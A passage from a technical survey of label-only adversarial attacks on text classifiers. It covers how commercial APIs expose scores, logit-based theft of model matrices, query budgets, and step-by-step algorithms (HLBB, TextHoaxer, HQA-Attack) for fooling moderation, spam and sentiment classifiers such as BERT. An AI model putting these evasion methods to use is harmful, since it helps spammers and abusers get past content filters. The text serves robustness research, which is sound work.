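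Whether an attacker needs a label-only attack on a language model depends partly on which model the company uses. Formento and colleagues justify their attack by pointing to closed commercial models such as ChatGPT, but they test it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. If a service ran either model unmodified, an attacker who knew its prompt could compute gradients and probabilities on their own copy. Simulating a closed model is a reasonable way to study one, but the experiments don't show that the models tested are closed in practice.

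### What the interfaces return

The claim that interfaces hide their scores is easier to check, because providers document what their services return. According to AWS's reference page for *DetectSentiment*, part of Amazon Comprehend, the response contains a sentiment label and separate scores for "mixed", "negative", "neutral" and "positive". In AWS's sample response, the label is "positive", with a score of 0.94992071056365967.

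The table covers this and other widely known services. The chat interfaces are included because people also use language models as classifiers.

| Service | What a query returns | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud sentiment analysis | a score from −1.0 to 1.0 and a magnitude, but no label | 2026 |
| Google Cloud topic classification and moderation | categories, each with a confidence score | 2026 |
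| Amazon Comprehend sentiment analysis | a label and four scores | 2026 |
| Perspective API | a score for each attribute, such as toxicity | 2026; closes on December 31 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | a yes or no and a score for each category | 2025 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | a severity level for each category | 2025 |
| OpenAI chat models | text, with token probabilities for some models | 2025 |
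| Google Gemini models | text, with token probabilities for some models | 2025 |
| Anthropic Claude models | text only | 2025 |

All six dedicated classification services return more information than a label. Azure's severity levels are the closest to hard labels because a small change in the text may not change the level, but an attacker can still see when a text drops from one level to another. On this evidence, score-based attacks are realistic for a paying customer of the best-known services.

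Google's sentiment service fits the realism argument especially poorly. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their label-only attack on two real services, including this one. But according to Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*, the service returns a score for the text's overall emotional leaning and a magnitude for the amount of emotion, not a positive or negative label. Google advises customers to choose their own threshold for what counts as positive. Liu and colleagues would have had to turn the score into a label themselves before running an attack that ignores scores.

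Google's service already returned a score before the HQA-Attack experiment. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language API v1beta1 Deprecation Notice* shows that it returned a score and a magnitude in 2019, and the TextBugger attack relied on its confidence values in 2018. The HQA-Attack experiment is still a fair test of how well a label-only method works on a commercial model, but it doesn't show that an attacker would need such a method.

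Google's sentiment score isn't a probability, and the examples in the documentation have only one decimal place. Even a score this coarse can guide an attack, though. Suppose the toy film-review classifier from the earlier sections converted its probability $p$ to Google's scale as $2p - 1$ and rounded the result:

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| original review | 0.83 | 0.7 |
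| "honest" → "frank" | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| "funny" → "comical" | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| "refreshingly" → "startlingly" | 0.57 | 0.1 |

The rounded scores still rank the three replacements correctly. In a long review, each word has less influence, so rounding would hide more of the differences.

Google's other text services help an attacker more directly. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.language.v2* lists a numerical confidence for every topic and every category of harmful content. *Cloud Natural Language v2 API* describes a newer moderation model that adds a severity score for some categories.

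Perspective, a free Google service that many researchers have used to measure toxic language, scores comments for toxicity, insults, threats and similar attributes. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to an alternative. Requests for access or a larger quota had to arrive by February 2026.

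### Log-probabilities from chat models

Chat models fit the argument better, but some interfaces return log-probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) it might have written. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative" serve as confidence scores. In the toy review, replacing "refreshingly" with "startlingly" would lower the log-probability of "positive" from −0.19 to −0.56, although the answer would still be "positive".

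OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface in December 2023. Three months later, two papers showed that such outputs could reveal part of a model's design: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024).

Both teams exploited the last step of a language model's calculation. The model represents the text so far as a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

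$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while $d$ is typically a few thousand. So although $z$ is a long list of numbers, its possible values fill only a $d$-dimensional space. An attacker who collects more than $d$ complete lists can find $d$ by counting the independent directions among them, and can also recover $W$ up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Interfaces returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they also had a setting called logit bias, which let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker could reconstruct the full list of log-probabilities by raising a few tokens at a time into the visible group and correcting for the bias. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

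OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, to protect their models from theft. OpenAI's change stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities that users saw. This made the matrix much harder to steal, but it did little to stop attacks on text classification, which need the log-probabilities of only a few label words. Those words are usually among the most likely tokens because the prompt asks for one of them, so attackers could still get their scores.

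OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, came without log-probabilities. In 2025, Anthropic's interface offered none, while OpenAI's and Google's offered them for some models only. When Formento and colleagues published their claim that closed models reveal nothing but their output, it was therefore true of only some commercial models. Even a model that returns only text may reveal more if the user can ask how confident it is, and their attack exploits this.

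### How many queries can an attacker afford?

The papers that appeal to realism don't agree on how many queries are realistic. Ye and colleagues criticise HLBB for assuming that attackers can send unlimited queries, when deployed systems usually limit them. Liu and colleagues allow 1,000 queries per text in their main experiments, but only 350 on the Google and Alibaba services. *LimeAttack* allows 100, and supports this figure by noting that Hugging Face, which hosts models, typically limits users of its free interface to 200 calls a minute.

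That limit restricts an attacker's speed rather than the total number of queries. At 200 calls a minute, a 100-query attack would take 30 seconds and a 1,000-query attack five minutes. In a day, an attacker could send 288,000 queries, enough to attack 288 texts with 1,000 queries each. A per-minute limit seriously hinders only an attacker with a great many texts to alter or very little time.

Cost matters more when there are many texts. At the prices Li and Yang gave for Google's service, a 1,000-query attack on one fake review costs at most a dollar, but altering 10,000 reviews separately would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

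Lowd and Meek considered spammers who could use the results of one set of queries for many messages. They estimated that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for finding a list of good words that gets 10 million messages past a filter, or one query per hundred messages. For a filter protecting only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries might be too many. Most word-substitution attacks start a new search for every text, so they can't share queries across messages in this way. An attack that looks efficient at 100 queries per text would require a lot of queries from a spammer, but perhaps quite few from someone trying to get one news article past a filter.

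These figures assume that the attacker can get an answer to every query. A customer of a commercial service can, but a spammer may have to infer the label from whether a message arrives. Graham-Cumming argues that blocking all feedback, including non-delivery reports and web bugs, trivially defeats attacks that depend on it. A spammer can get around this by opening an account with the same email provider, provided that the filter treats all accounts alike. If the filter learns from each user's own mail, that account shows only how its own filter behaves.

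So the label-only setting can also overstate what an attacker knows. Someone who sends a message to a stranger and never hears back doesn't learn the label that a hard-label attack requires.

### What do real attackers change?

Most research on word substitution counts an attack as successful only if its changes are small and look natural. Real spammers have often ignored that condition. Lowd and Meek describe spammers who wrote "vi@gra" to hide a suspicious word, or padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Readers could easily see both tricks, but a spammer mainly needs the recipient to understand the offer, which can still be clear after a lot of clumsy editing.

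Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made a general version of this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that research had concentrated on tiny changes to a given input without showing which real attackers are limited to such changes. Many attackers can choose their own starting point and change it as much as they like, as long as the result still serves their purpose. They have no reason to value similarity to an original text in itself.

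In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues fooled hate-speech classifiers with little effort by adding typing errors, removing the spaces between words and appending harmless words such as "love". A reader would notice these changes but still understand the insult. The study did not measure how often real users try such crude methods.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial machine-learning detector. They found simple tricks, such as blurred or altered logos, rather than signs of a mathematical search. Phishing pages are partly visual, so this is indirect evidence about attacks on text classifiers. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how the attacker arrived at it.

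Chen, Gao and colleagues brought the criticism to language research in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). They proposed testing attacks on security tasks, such as detecting spam and false information, and showed that simple rules could achieve an attacker's practical aims. In response, Liu and colleagues accepted that the criticism may be reasonable for security, but argued that high-quality adversarial texts are still useful for testing models, explaining them and providing extra training data.

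This reply weakens the case for using only labels. A company that wants to test or retrain its own classifier has the scores and gradients, and would get better results by using them. Liu and colleagues answer that black-box attacks better simulate a real attacker's conditions, but this relies on the security argument they have just set aside. Label-only testing makes more sense for outsiders, such as researchers checking a company's moderation system without its cooperation.

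Subtle changes do matter to some attackers. A fake review has to persuade readers as well as pass a filter, so strange wording could ruin it. Readers can judge whether the review sounds natural and what it claims, but they can't compare it with the attacker's original draft, which they never see. The attacker could therefore rewrite it completely, which a word-substitution attack doesn't allow.

### Which systems fit the argument

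The strength of the argument depends on what the attacker can see. A company might send its users' comments to a commercial moderation service, receive a score for each one, and delete those above a threshold. The company sees the scores, but commenters see only whether their comments appear. The same classifier is therefore soft-label for the service's customers and hard-label for commenters. Papers that justify label-only attacks as realistic usually discuss the customer's interface, although their argument fits the commenter much better.

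A commenter who finds out which service the company uses may be able to see the scores by opening an account there and testing comments privately. The commenter still wouldn't know the company's threshold, since services like Google Cloud's let the customer choose it, but could aim for a score well past any likely threshold. This would take one or two attempts on the company's own site instead of hundreds.

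That shortcut fails when a company trains its own classifier and shows users only the outcome. Social networks, shops and email providers can work this way, and for them the first two assumptions hold. Whether an attacker can send enough queries then depends on how easily the company lets people open accounts and try again. The case for synonym replacement is strongest when the text must also read well, as a fake review must, and weakest for spam and abuse, where crude changes are often enough to evade the classifier.

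Among chat models, the case for label-only attacks applies to those that return no log-probabilities. It is strongest when the model is built into another product that fixes the prompt and passes on only the label, as in the earlier shop example.

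## How to search for an adversarial text from labels alone

Near the original text, most single replacements leave the label unchanged, as in the toy review, so a label-only search that starts there gets little guidance on which replacements to make. Many label-only attacks therefore start by altering the text heavily, until the classifier mislabels it. They then move back towards the original, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. The heavily altered text usually reads badly, but from then on the attacker always has a text that fools the classifier, and each query shows whether a text closer to the original still does.

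The attacker still needs a way to tell better texts from worse ones, and similarity to the original takes over this job from the confidence score. A sentence encoder on the attacker's own machine can compute it, so it costs no queries. Liu and colleagues write the task as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where every word of $x'$ is either the original word or a member of its synonym set.

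Maheshwary and colleagues build the label condition into the objective. A text that the classifier mislabels is scored by its similarity to the original, while a text it labels correctly scores minus infinity. This objective jumps wherever the label switches between right and wrong, so the attacker can't follow a gradient and has to compare individual texts.

### The Boundary Attack on images

The precedent comes from image classification. Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which works as follows:

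1. Draw every pixel at random. If the classifier still gives the original label, draw again.
2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the distance to the original image stays the same, and query the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, or else go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2.

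The attack uses its sideways steps to search the boundary between right and wrong labels for places closer to the original text. If the steps are short enough that the boundary is nearly flat over their length, about half of them should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens its steps when far fewer than half do, and otherwise lengthens them.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those found by gradient-based attacks, but it took 1.2 million queries per image on average. DeepFool, one of the gradient-based attacks, needed only 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. An attacker who just wants a change too small to notice can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier.

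Brendel and colleagues wrote that their attack "inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks", but Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on spam filters had already searched in the same direction. Brendel and colleagues cite that work but set it aside as specific to simple classifiers. Their advance was to make a reversed search work on deep networks.

Both the steps and the starting point have to be adapted for text. An image attack can move 1% of the way back to the original, but the smallest step in a word-substitution attack is to restore one word or swap one synonym for another. Finding a first adversarial image is "trivial in most cases", according to Brendel and colleagues, since random noise usually works. A word-substitution attack can use only synonyms of the original words, and for some texts no combination of synonyms changes the label.

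### Earlier label-only attacks on text

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem of small steps by searching among vectors instead of words. They trained a generator to turn a vector of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter to do the reverse. To attack a sentence, they converted it to a vector, added random noise, generated new sentences from the noisy vectors and queried the classifier with them.

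The first version of the search widened the range of noise until a label changed. The second started with a wide range and, whenever it found a sentence with a changed label, sampled again within that sentence's distance from the original. The second version was about four times as fast and gave similar results.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on textual entailment, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the method fooled their most accurate classifier by changing "The man is walking his dog" to "A man is winning a race", which has little in common with the original except that it is about a man. In a small pilot study, participants judged the altered sentences for this classifier similar to the originals in 58% of their answers. A generator that isn't restricted to synonyms of the original words can produce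 text with a very different meaning. Maheshwary and colleagues also object that such generators are hard to train and need a collection of suitable texts.

*TextDecepter* (2020) uses synonyms but searches forwards from the original text. It compensates for the lack of scores by testing each synonym on shorter pieces of the text, some of which lie closer to the decision boundary than the whole text does.

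Suppose a longer toy review reads, "A refreshingly honest and funny film. I loved it. The ending is dull." Let "loved" weigh +1.5 and "dull" −1.2, with the other weights and the bias as before. TextDecepter first gets a label for each sentence on its own. The first two are positive and the last is negative. It then looks for the smallest groups of positive sentences that turn the negative one positive when joined to it. The first sentence can do this alone, but "I loved it" can't. The paper calls the combination of the first and last sentences an aggregate.

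These are the hidden logits and the labels for the adjectives, which TextDecepter tries before adverbs:

| Replacement | Whole review | First sentence | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.9, positive | 1.6, positive | 0.4, positive |
| honest → frank | 1.7, positive | 1.4, positive | 0.2, positive |
| funny → comical | 1.1, positive | 0.8, positive | −0.4, negative |

The attack rejects "frank", which changes none of the labels, and keeps "comical", which changes the aggregate's label. With "comical" in place, replacing "refreshingly" with "startlingly" lowers the whole review's score to −0.2, making its label negative. TextDecepter would then restore any original word whose replacement was unnecessary, but here both replacements are necessary.

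The method assumes that the effects of separate sentences add up, which is true of the toy classifier but only roughly true of BERT. The number of sentence combinations can also double with each extra sentence. If a text has only one sentence, like the original toy review, the aggregate is the whole text, so there is no easier test to run and the attack fails.

BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 42.3% on MR with 190 queries per text, and from 88.3% to 30.9% on IMDB with 1,720 queries per text. Without the aggregates, it fell only to 75.0% on MR and 63.2% on IMDB. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, lowered accuracy much further on the same samples with fewer queries.

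Neither of these attacks combined the reversed search with synonym replacement, which was HLBB's real novelty.

### HLBB: a random start and the way back

HLBB finds a starting text, restores as many original words as it easily can, and then improves the remaining substitutions with a genetic algorithm.

To find a starting text, the attack picks 30% of the word positions at random. It replaces the word at each position in turn with a random synonym from a set of up to 50, and queries the classifier after each replacement. This stage ends when the label changes or the positions run out.

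In the toy review, replacing all three weighted words gives "a startlingly frank and comical film", which the classifier labels "negative" with a logit of −0.7. The example does not follow HLBB's limit, which would not allow replacing three words out of six.

The second stage is back-substitution. HLBB restores each replaced word on its own, with the other replacements still in place, and queries the result:

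| Word restored | Hidden logit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.7 | negative |
| honest | −0.5 | negative |
| funny | 0.1 | positive |
| refreshingly | 0.6 | positive |

HLBB drops the restorations that bring back the correct label and sorts the rest by how similar they make the text to the original. It then makes them in that order, stopping before the label would change back. Here, only "honest" can be restored without returning the review to "positive", so the replacements for "refreshingly" and "funny" remain. The result, "a startlingly honest and comical film", is the same text that TextFooler found using scores.

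If the attack replaced "refreshingly" last, it would need eight queries to reach this point, including one for the original text, compared with TextFooler's nine. But a random start works better in this toy example than it would in practice, because each word has only one replacement and all three push the review towards "negative". Among 50 real synonyms, many have little effect or push the review towards "positive".

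Back-substitution needs at most two queries per replaced word, but the pseudocode stops at the first restoration that brings back the correct label, even if a word further down the list could be restored while keeping the text adversarial. Liu and colleagues also point out that HLBB sorts the words only once, although each restoration changes how much restoring the others would increase the similarity.

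Their own version sorts the words again after every restoration and tries the next word when one fails. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of replaced words. When they used this version in LeapAttack, another label-only attack, against a convolutional network, average similarity rose from 63.2% to 65.3% on MR and from 72.0% to 74.8% on AG's News. The order therefore makes a modest difference.

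### HLBB's genetic algorithm

After back-substitution, the attack may still be able to exchange the synonyms it couldn't remove for better ones. HLBB searches for these with a genetic algorithm, as Alzantot and colleagues did, but it measures fitness by similarity to the original text instead of the probability of a wrong label. Similarity can still rank the texts in the population when they all have the same wrong label.

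Mutation, the basic operation, works on one replaced word at a time. HLBB first tries to restore the original word. If that brings back the correct label, it tries every synonym in the set and picks the one that makes the whole text most similar to the original while keeping the label wrong. It accepts the change only if the text is at least as similar to the original as before.

The full algorithm runs like this:

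1. Mutate the text once at each replaced position. The resulting texts form the first population.
2. Set aside the text most similar to the original, which goes into the next population unchanged.
3. Select two parents at random, favouring the more similar texts.
4. Make 29 children from these parents by crossover, which mixes the parents' words at random. Discard children that get the correct label, as well as those less similar to the original than the text set aside in step 2.
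5. Mutate each remaining child at one random position, unless that position already has its original word.
6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 100 generations, mutating each position at most 25 times.

The population has 30 texts. The algorithm's chance of selecting a text with similarity $z$ is proportional to $e^z$, so it selects a text with a similarity of 0.90 only about 11% more often than one with 0.80. Most of the improvement comes from mutation and from discarding weak children.

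To give the genetic algorithm more substitutions to choose from, we add a second synonym for two words in the toy example: "pleasantly" (+0.2) for "refreshingly" and "amusing" (+0.4) for "funny". The similarity scores below are invented.

| Replacements in the text | Similarity | Hidden logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| startlingly, comical | 0.78 | −0.5 | negative |
| startlingly, amusing | 0.82 | −0.2 | negative |
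| pleasantly, comical | 0.84 | −0.2 | negative |
| pleasantly, amusing | 0.88 | 0.1 | positive |

The search starts with the text in the first row. Mutating "comical" produces the second row, and mutating "startlingly" produces the third. Both are improvements. Crossover can then combine "pleasantly" with "amusing", which gives the most similar text, but the classifier labels it correctly, so HLBB discards it. The attack ends with "a pleasantly honest and comical film". Finding a better text in this example would require a different synonym set.

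### Results against BERT

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked the same samples as Jin and colleagues had with TextFooler. These are the results for BERT, with the Yahoo collection of questions and answers added:

| Collection | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After HLBB | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, HLBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| IMDB | 90.0% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
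| Yelp | 96.5% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Yahoo | 79.1% | 18.2% | 8.0% | 17.7% | 4.5% |

HLBB lowered BERT's accuracy further than TextFooler did on every dataset, and changed fewer words. But the two attacks followed different rules, so these results don't show that labels are as useful to an attacker as scores.

Maheshwary and colleagues say that HLBB cut after-attack accuracy by at least 32% compared with TextFooler across all datasets and models, but their own Yelp results contradict this. The reduction for BERT was about 21%, and a recurrent network's after-attack accuracy was slightly higher under HLBB (3.2%) than under TextFooler (2.1%). They also filtered out altered texts with more than 25% of their words changed, without saying whether these counted as failed attacks.

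They then left out one or both of the later stages to see what each contributed. These are the shares of words changed and the similarity scores for BERT:

| Stages used | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 24.3% | 0.57 |
| Start and back-substitution | 6.0% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 0.74 |
| Start and genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 0.81 | 7.2% | 0.74 |
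| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 0.80 |

In an average IMDB review of 215 words, the random start changes about 43. Back-substitution alone reduces this to 13, and the full attack reduces it to 7. Most of the reduction therefore comes from back-substitution, the stage that uses the fewest resources. Skipping it also made the genetic algorithm at least five times slower, because the algorithm had many more positions to handle.

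The genetic algorithm matters more for short texts. On SNLI, an entailment dataset whose sentences average eight words, back-substitution raised the similarity score only from 0.22 to 0.26, while the full attack reached 0.45. In a short sentence, the attack can restore few original words and still fool the classifier, so it depends more on finding better synonyms for the rest.

The starting text also affects the final one, because the later stages can't fully make up for a bad starting text. When Maheshwary and colleagues let the first stage use any word in the vocabulary instead of synonyms, the share of words changed in the final text rose from 10.7% to 18.0% on MR and from 6.7% to 15.3% on Yelp.

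Adversarial texts from HLBB often work only on the model they were made for. IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT lowered a convolutional network's accuracy only from 89.2% to 85.0%. HLBB probably contributes to this by moving each text back toward the original until BERT only just misclassifies it. Another model with a slightly different decision boundary can easily classify such a text correctly. The texts transferred better on SNLI, where the attack changed a larger share of the words.

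### Where the reversed search can fail

Whether HLBB succeeds depends entirely on the random start. The later stages can only improve a text that the classifier already mislabels, and they can't undo the wrong label. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by reporting a single after-attack accuracy for four attacks that share the same starting procedure, and comparing them only on similarity and perturbation rate.

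For BERT, that shared accuracy was 1.0% on MR and 0.1% on IMDB, well below the 7.4% and 1.1% in HLBB's own paper. The difference is probably due to looser limits, since an attacker who accepts a worse starting text will find one more often. Against a convolutional network, the random starts on MR changed 39% of the words on average, which HLBB's 30% limit would not normally allow.

If a strict limit lets the attacker replace only two of the toy review's three weighted words, just one of the three possible pairs changes the label. An attacker who picks a pair at random therefore fails two times out of three. *LimeAttack* also criticises this dependence on the random start, and replaces the random choice with an estimate of which words matter.

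The other weakness is the number of queries. HLBB had no query budget, and Maheshwary and colleagues don't report how many queries it used, but its settings give a rough upper limit. An IMDB review has about 13 replaced words left after back-substitution. HLBB can mutate each of them 25 times, and one mutation may take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for synonyms. Mutation alone could therefore take more than 16,000 queries, though the part-of-speech filter would reduce this. By comparison, TextFooler used 1,134 queries per IMDB review.

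HLBB, as Maheshwary and colleagues describe it, checks the label of every synonym and then compares their similarities. An attacker could make fewer queries by sorting the synonyms from most to least similar and stopping at the first one that keeps the label wrong, since computing similarity doesn't require querying the classifier.

When Liu and colleagues attacked BERT using HLBB with a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack changed 14.5% of the words on MR and 5.6% on IMDB, compared with 10.7% and 3.1% in the original paper. The original paper's 25% filter may explain some of the difference, but a search that stops early also has less time to improve its text.

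Later attacks try to use fewer queries, mostly by replacing the genetic algorithm. The first two stages have stayed in use longer, and the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues still begins with random synonyms and back-substitution. *PivotAttack*, from the same year, abandons the reversed search, which it calls "outside-in", because it takes too many queries. It starts from the original text, looks for small groups of words that keep the label from changing, and then alters those words.

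## Attacks designed for a limited number of queries

Attacks developed after HLBB usually have a query budget, often 1,000 or fewer per text. Most keep HLBB's random start and back-substitution but use the remaining queries differently.

### Why papers fix a budget

Queries cost money, and services limit how often customers can send them. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a service can also deny access to anyone who queries it heavily within a short period, which may end the attack. Query budgets also make comparisons between attacks fairer. A search that starts from a heavily altered text can keep improving it until the queries run out, so its results mean little unless readers know how many it used.

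The budgets themselves are conventions. Ye and colleagues call 1,000 queries per text "relatively tight", while Yu and colleagues allow 2,000 for text classification and 500 for textual entailment. Guo and colleagues base theirs on the average number of queries that TextFooler, which sees confidence scores, needs on each collection:

| Collection | Tiny budget | Tight budget | Moderate budget | TextFooler's queries | Words per text |
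|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 100 | 150 | 110 | 20 |
| AG's News | 100 | 200 | 300 | 255 | 43 |
| Yelp | 200 | 400 | 600 | 406 | 152 |
| IMDB | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 733 | 215 |

Scaling the budget this way accounts for text length. A fixed budget of 1,000 queries gives an attacker 50 queries per word for an average MR snippet, but fewer than five per word for an average IMDB review.

### Where the queries go

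A search that starts from an altered text uses queries to find that text, restore original words, and try other synonyms for the words it can't restore. Restoring words can take a surprising number of queries in HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, because it sorts the changed words again after every restoration.

If the first word in the new order can always be restored, each restoration costs one query. If only the last word can be restored each time, a text with $n$ changed words costs

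$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

queries. Liu and colleagues take $n$ to be the length of the whole text, since in the worst case the random start changes every word. Against a convolutional network, their random starts changed 39% of the words on MR and 31% on IMDB, or about 8 and 67 words in texts of average length. The upper limits are then 36 queries for the MR snippet and 2,278 for the IMDB review, more than twice a 1,000-query budget. The real cost should be much lower, because most restorations will succeed while the text is still far from the decision boundary.

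Trying synonyms takes many queries too, especially for a whole population of texts. Ye and colleagues adapted TextBugger, an older attack that normally uses scores, to use only labels and the same random start as HLBB. With 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, the adapted TextBugger changed 15.1% of the words and HLBB changed 14.5%, so HLBB's genetic algorithm was hardly better at this budget than a method designed to use scores.

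An attack can use fewer queries by choosing which texts to submit based on similarity, which can be computed without querying the classifier, or by extracting more information from the labels it has already received.

### Directions in word-vector space

TextHoaxer, the attack by Ye and colleagues, improves a single altered text instead of a population. It represents the changes as a perturbation matrix $P$ with one row per word. Each row is the vector of the replacement minus the vector of the original word, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros. This turns the choice of words into a search through continuous space, where the attack can estimate which way to move:

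1. Add random numbers to the matrix, giving $V = P + \beta U$, where $U$ is the random direction and $\beta$ sets the size of the step.
2. Convert $V$ back into text. Starting with the longest rows, replace each original word with the synonym whose vector is closest to the point that the row indicates. Stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
3. Compare the new text $v$ with the current text $x_t$. The estimated direction of improvement for word $i$ is

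$$g_i = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(x, v) - \mathrm{Sim}(x, x_t)}{\beta}\, u_i$$

4. Move each row of $P$ in its estimated direction, and repeat.

If the random step made the text more similar to the original, the attack moves the same way; otherwise, it moves the opposite way. Two penalties keep replacements close to the original words and limit how many words change. The gradient here is of the similarity score, not the classifier's output. The attack uses the classifier's labels only to check whether a text is still adversarial.

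Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) also use gradients in *LeapAttack*, and note that an attacker can't calculate them directly from word replacements. According to Liu and colleagues, LeapAttack repeatedly moves its text closer to the decision boundary, estimates a gradient from random samples, and looks for words that fit the estimate.

Liu and colleagues object that both attacks waste queries because their estimates are inaccurate. This is plausible, because the space is very large. If each word vector has 300 numbers, the perturbation matrix for a 20-word text has 6,000 entries, and one random direction reveals little about the effect of each entry.

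### HQA-Attack's transition word

HQA-Attack estimates a direction for one word at a time. After back-substitution, it goes through the remaining changed words in a random order that favours replacements close to the originals. For each word, it does the following:

1. Pick five synonyms of the original word at random and try each in the text. Of those that leave the label wrong, keep the one that gives the highest similarity to the original text. This is the transition word, $\bar{w}$.
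2. Pick five synonyms of the transition word and compute the similarity of the text with each of them in place. This takes no queries.
3. Combine the results into a direction:

$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \left(v_{\bar{w}^{(j)}} - v_{\bar{w}}\right), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s^{(j)} - \bar{s}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \lvert s^{(l)} - \bar{s} \rvert}$$

4. Among the original word's synonyms, choose the one that lies most nearly in this direction from the transition word and keeps the label wrong.

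Here $k$ is 5, $v$ is a word's vector, $\bar{s}$ is the text's similarity when it contains the transition word, and $s^{(j)}$ is its similarity when it contains the $j$-th sampled synonym instead. $u$ moves towards synonyms that raise the similarity and away from those that lower it.

Suppose the attack is replacing "funny" in the toy review, and "comical" is the transition word. To keep the arithmetic short, let each word vector have only two numbers, and let the attack sample two synonyms instead of five. "Comical" is at (0, 0) with a similarity of 0.78, "amusing" is at (1, 0) with 0.82, and "hilarious" is at (0, 1) with 0.77. The two sampled synonyms differ from "comical" in similarity by +0.04 and −0.01, so their weights are 0.8 and −0.2, and the direction is (0.8, −0.2). A synonym such as "entertaining" at (2, −0.5) lies exactly in that direction, so the attack would prefer it without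 having computed its similarity.

The method can still need many queries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, step 4 has to query every synonym in the set before it finds one that keeps the label wrong.

They compared four attacks on BERT with 1,000 queries per text. Because all four share a starting procedure, they differ only in the quality of their altered texts. Each cell gives the similarity score and the share of words changed:

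| Collection | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.63; 14.5% | 0.67; 11.9% | 0.62; 14.6% | 0.74; 11.1% |
| AG's News | 0.61; 17.8% | 0.63; 15.8% | 0.63; 16.1% | 0.74; 11.0% |
| Yahoo | 0.69; 7.5% | 0.70; 6.8% | 0.67; 7.4% | 0.76; 5.6% |
| Yelp | 0.72; 10.4% | 0.74; 9.6% | 0.73; 9.9% | 0.82; 6.8% |
| IMDB | 0.83; 5.6% | 0.85; 5.2% | 0.84; 5.0% | 0.89; 3.6% |

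HQA-Attack did best on both measures throughout. Its advantage over TextHoaxer in words changed was less than a fifth of a word per snippet on MR, but about two words per item on AG's News.

The direction formula probably explains little of this advantage. Liu and colleagues also ran a version without it, which picked any random synonym that kept the label wrong. These are the similarity scores against a convolutional network, again with 1,000 queries:

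| Collection | LeapAttack | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack, random synonyms | Full HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| AG's News | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Yahoo | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| IMDB | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Even with random synonyms, HQA-Attack beat both gradient-based attacks on every dataset. In a separate test on a recurrent network, raising $k$ from 5 to 15 made almost no difference, although it should give a better estimate of the direction. Most of the benefit seems to come from alternating between back-substitution and new replacements.

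### Learning which words matter

TextHacker and LimeAttack both use label changes to estimate the importance of words, but they look for those changes in different places.

TextHacker starts from an adversarial text. Yu and colleagues reason that replacing words in the original rarely changes its label, whereas small changes to an adversarial text often restore the correct label. Lowd and Meek relied on the same effect in 2005, when they tested words in messages that a filter barely classified as spam.

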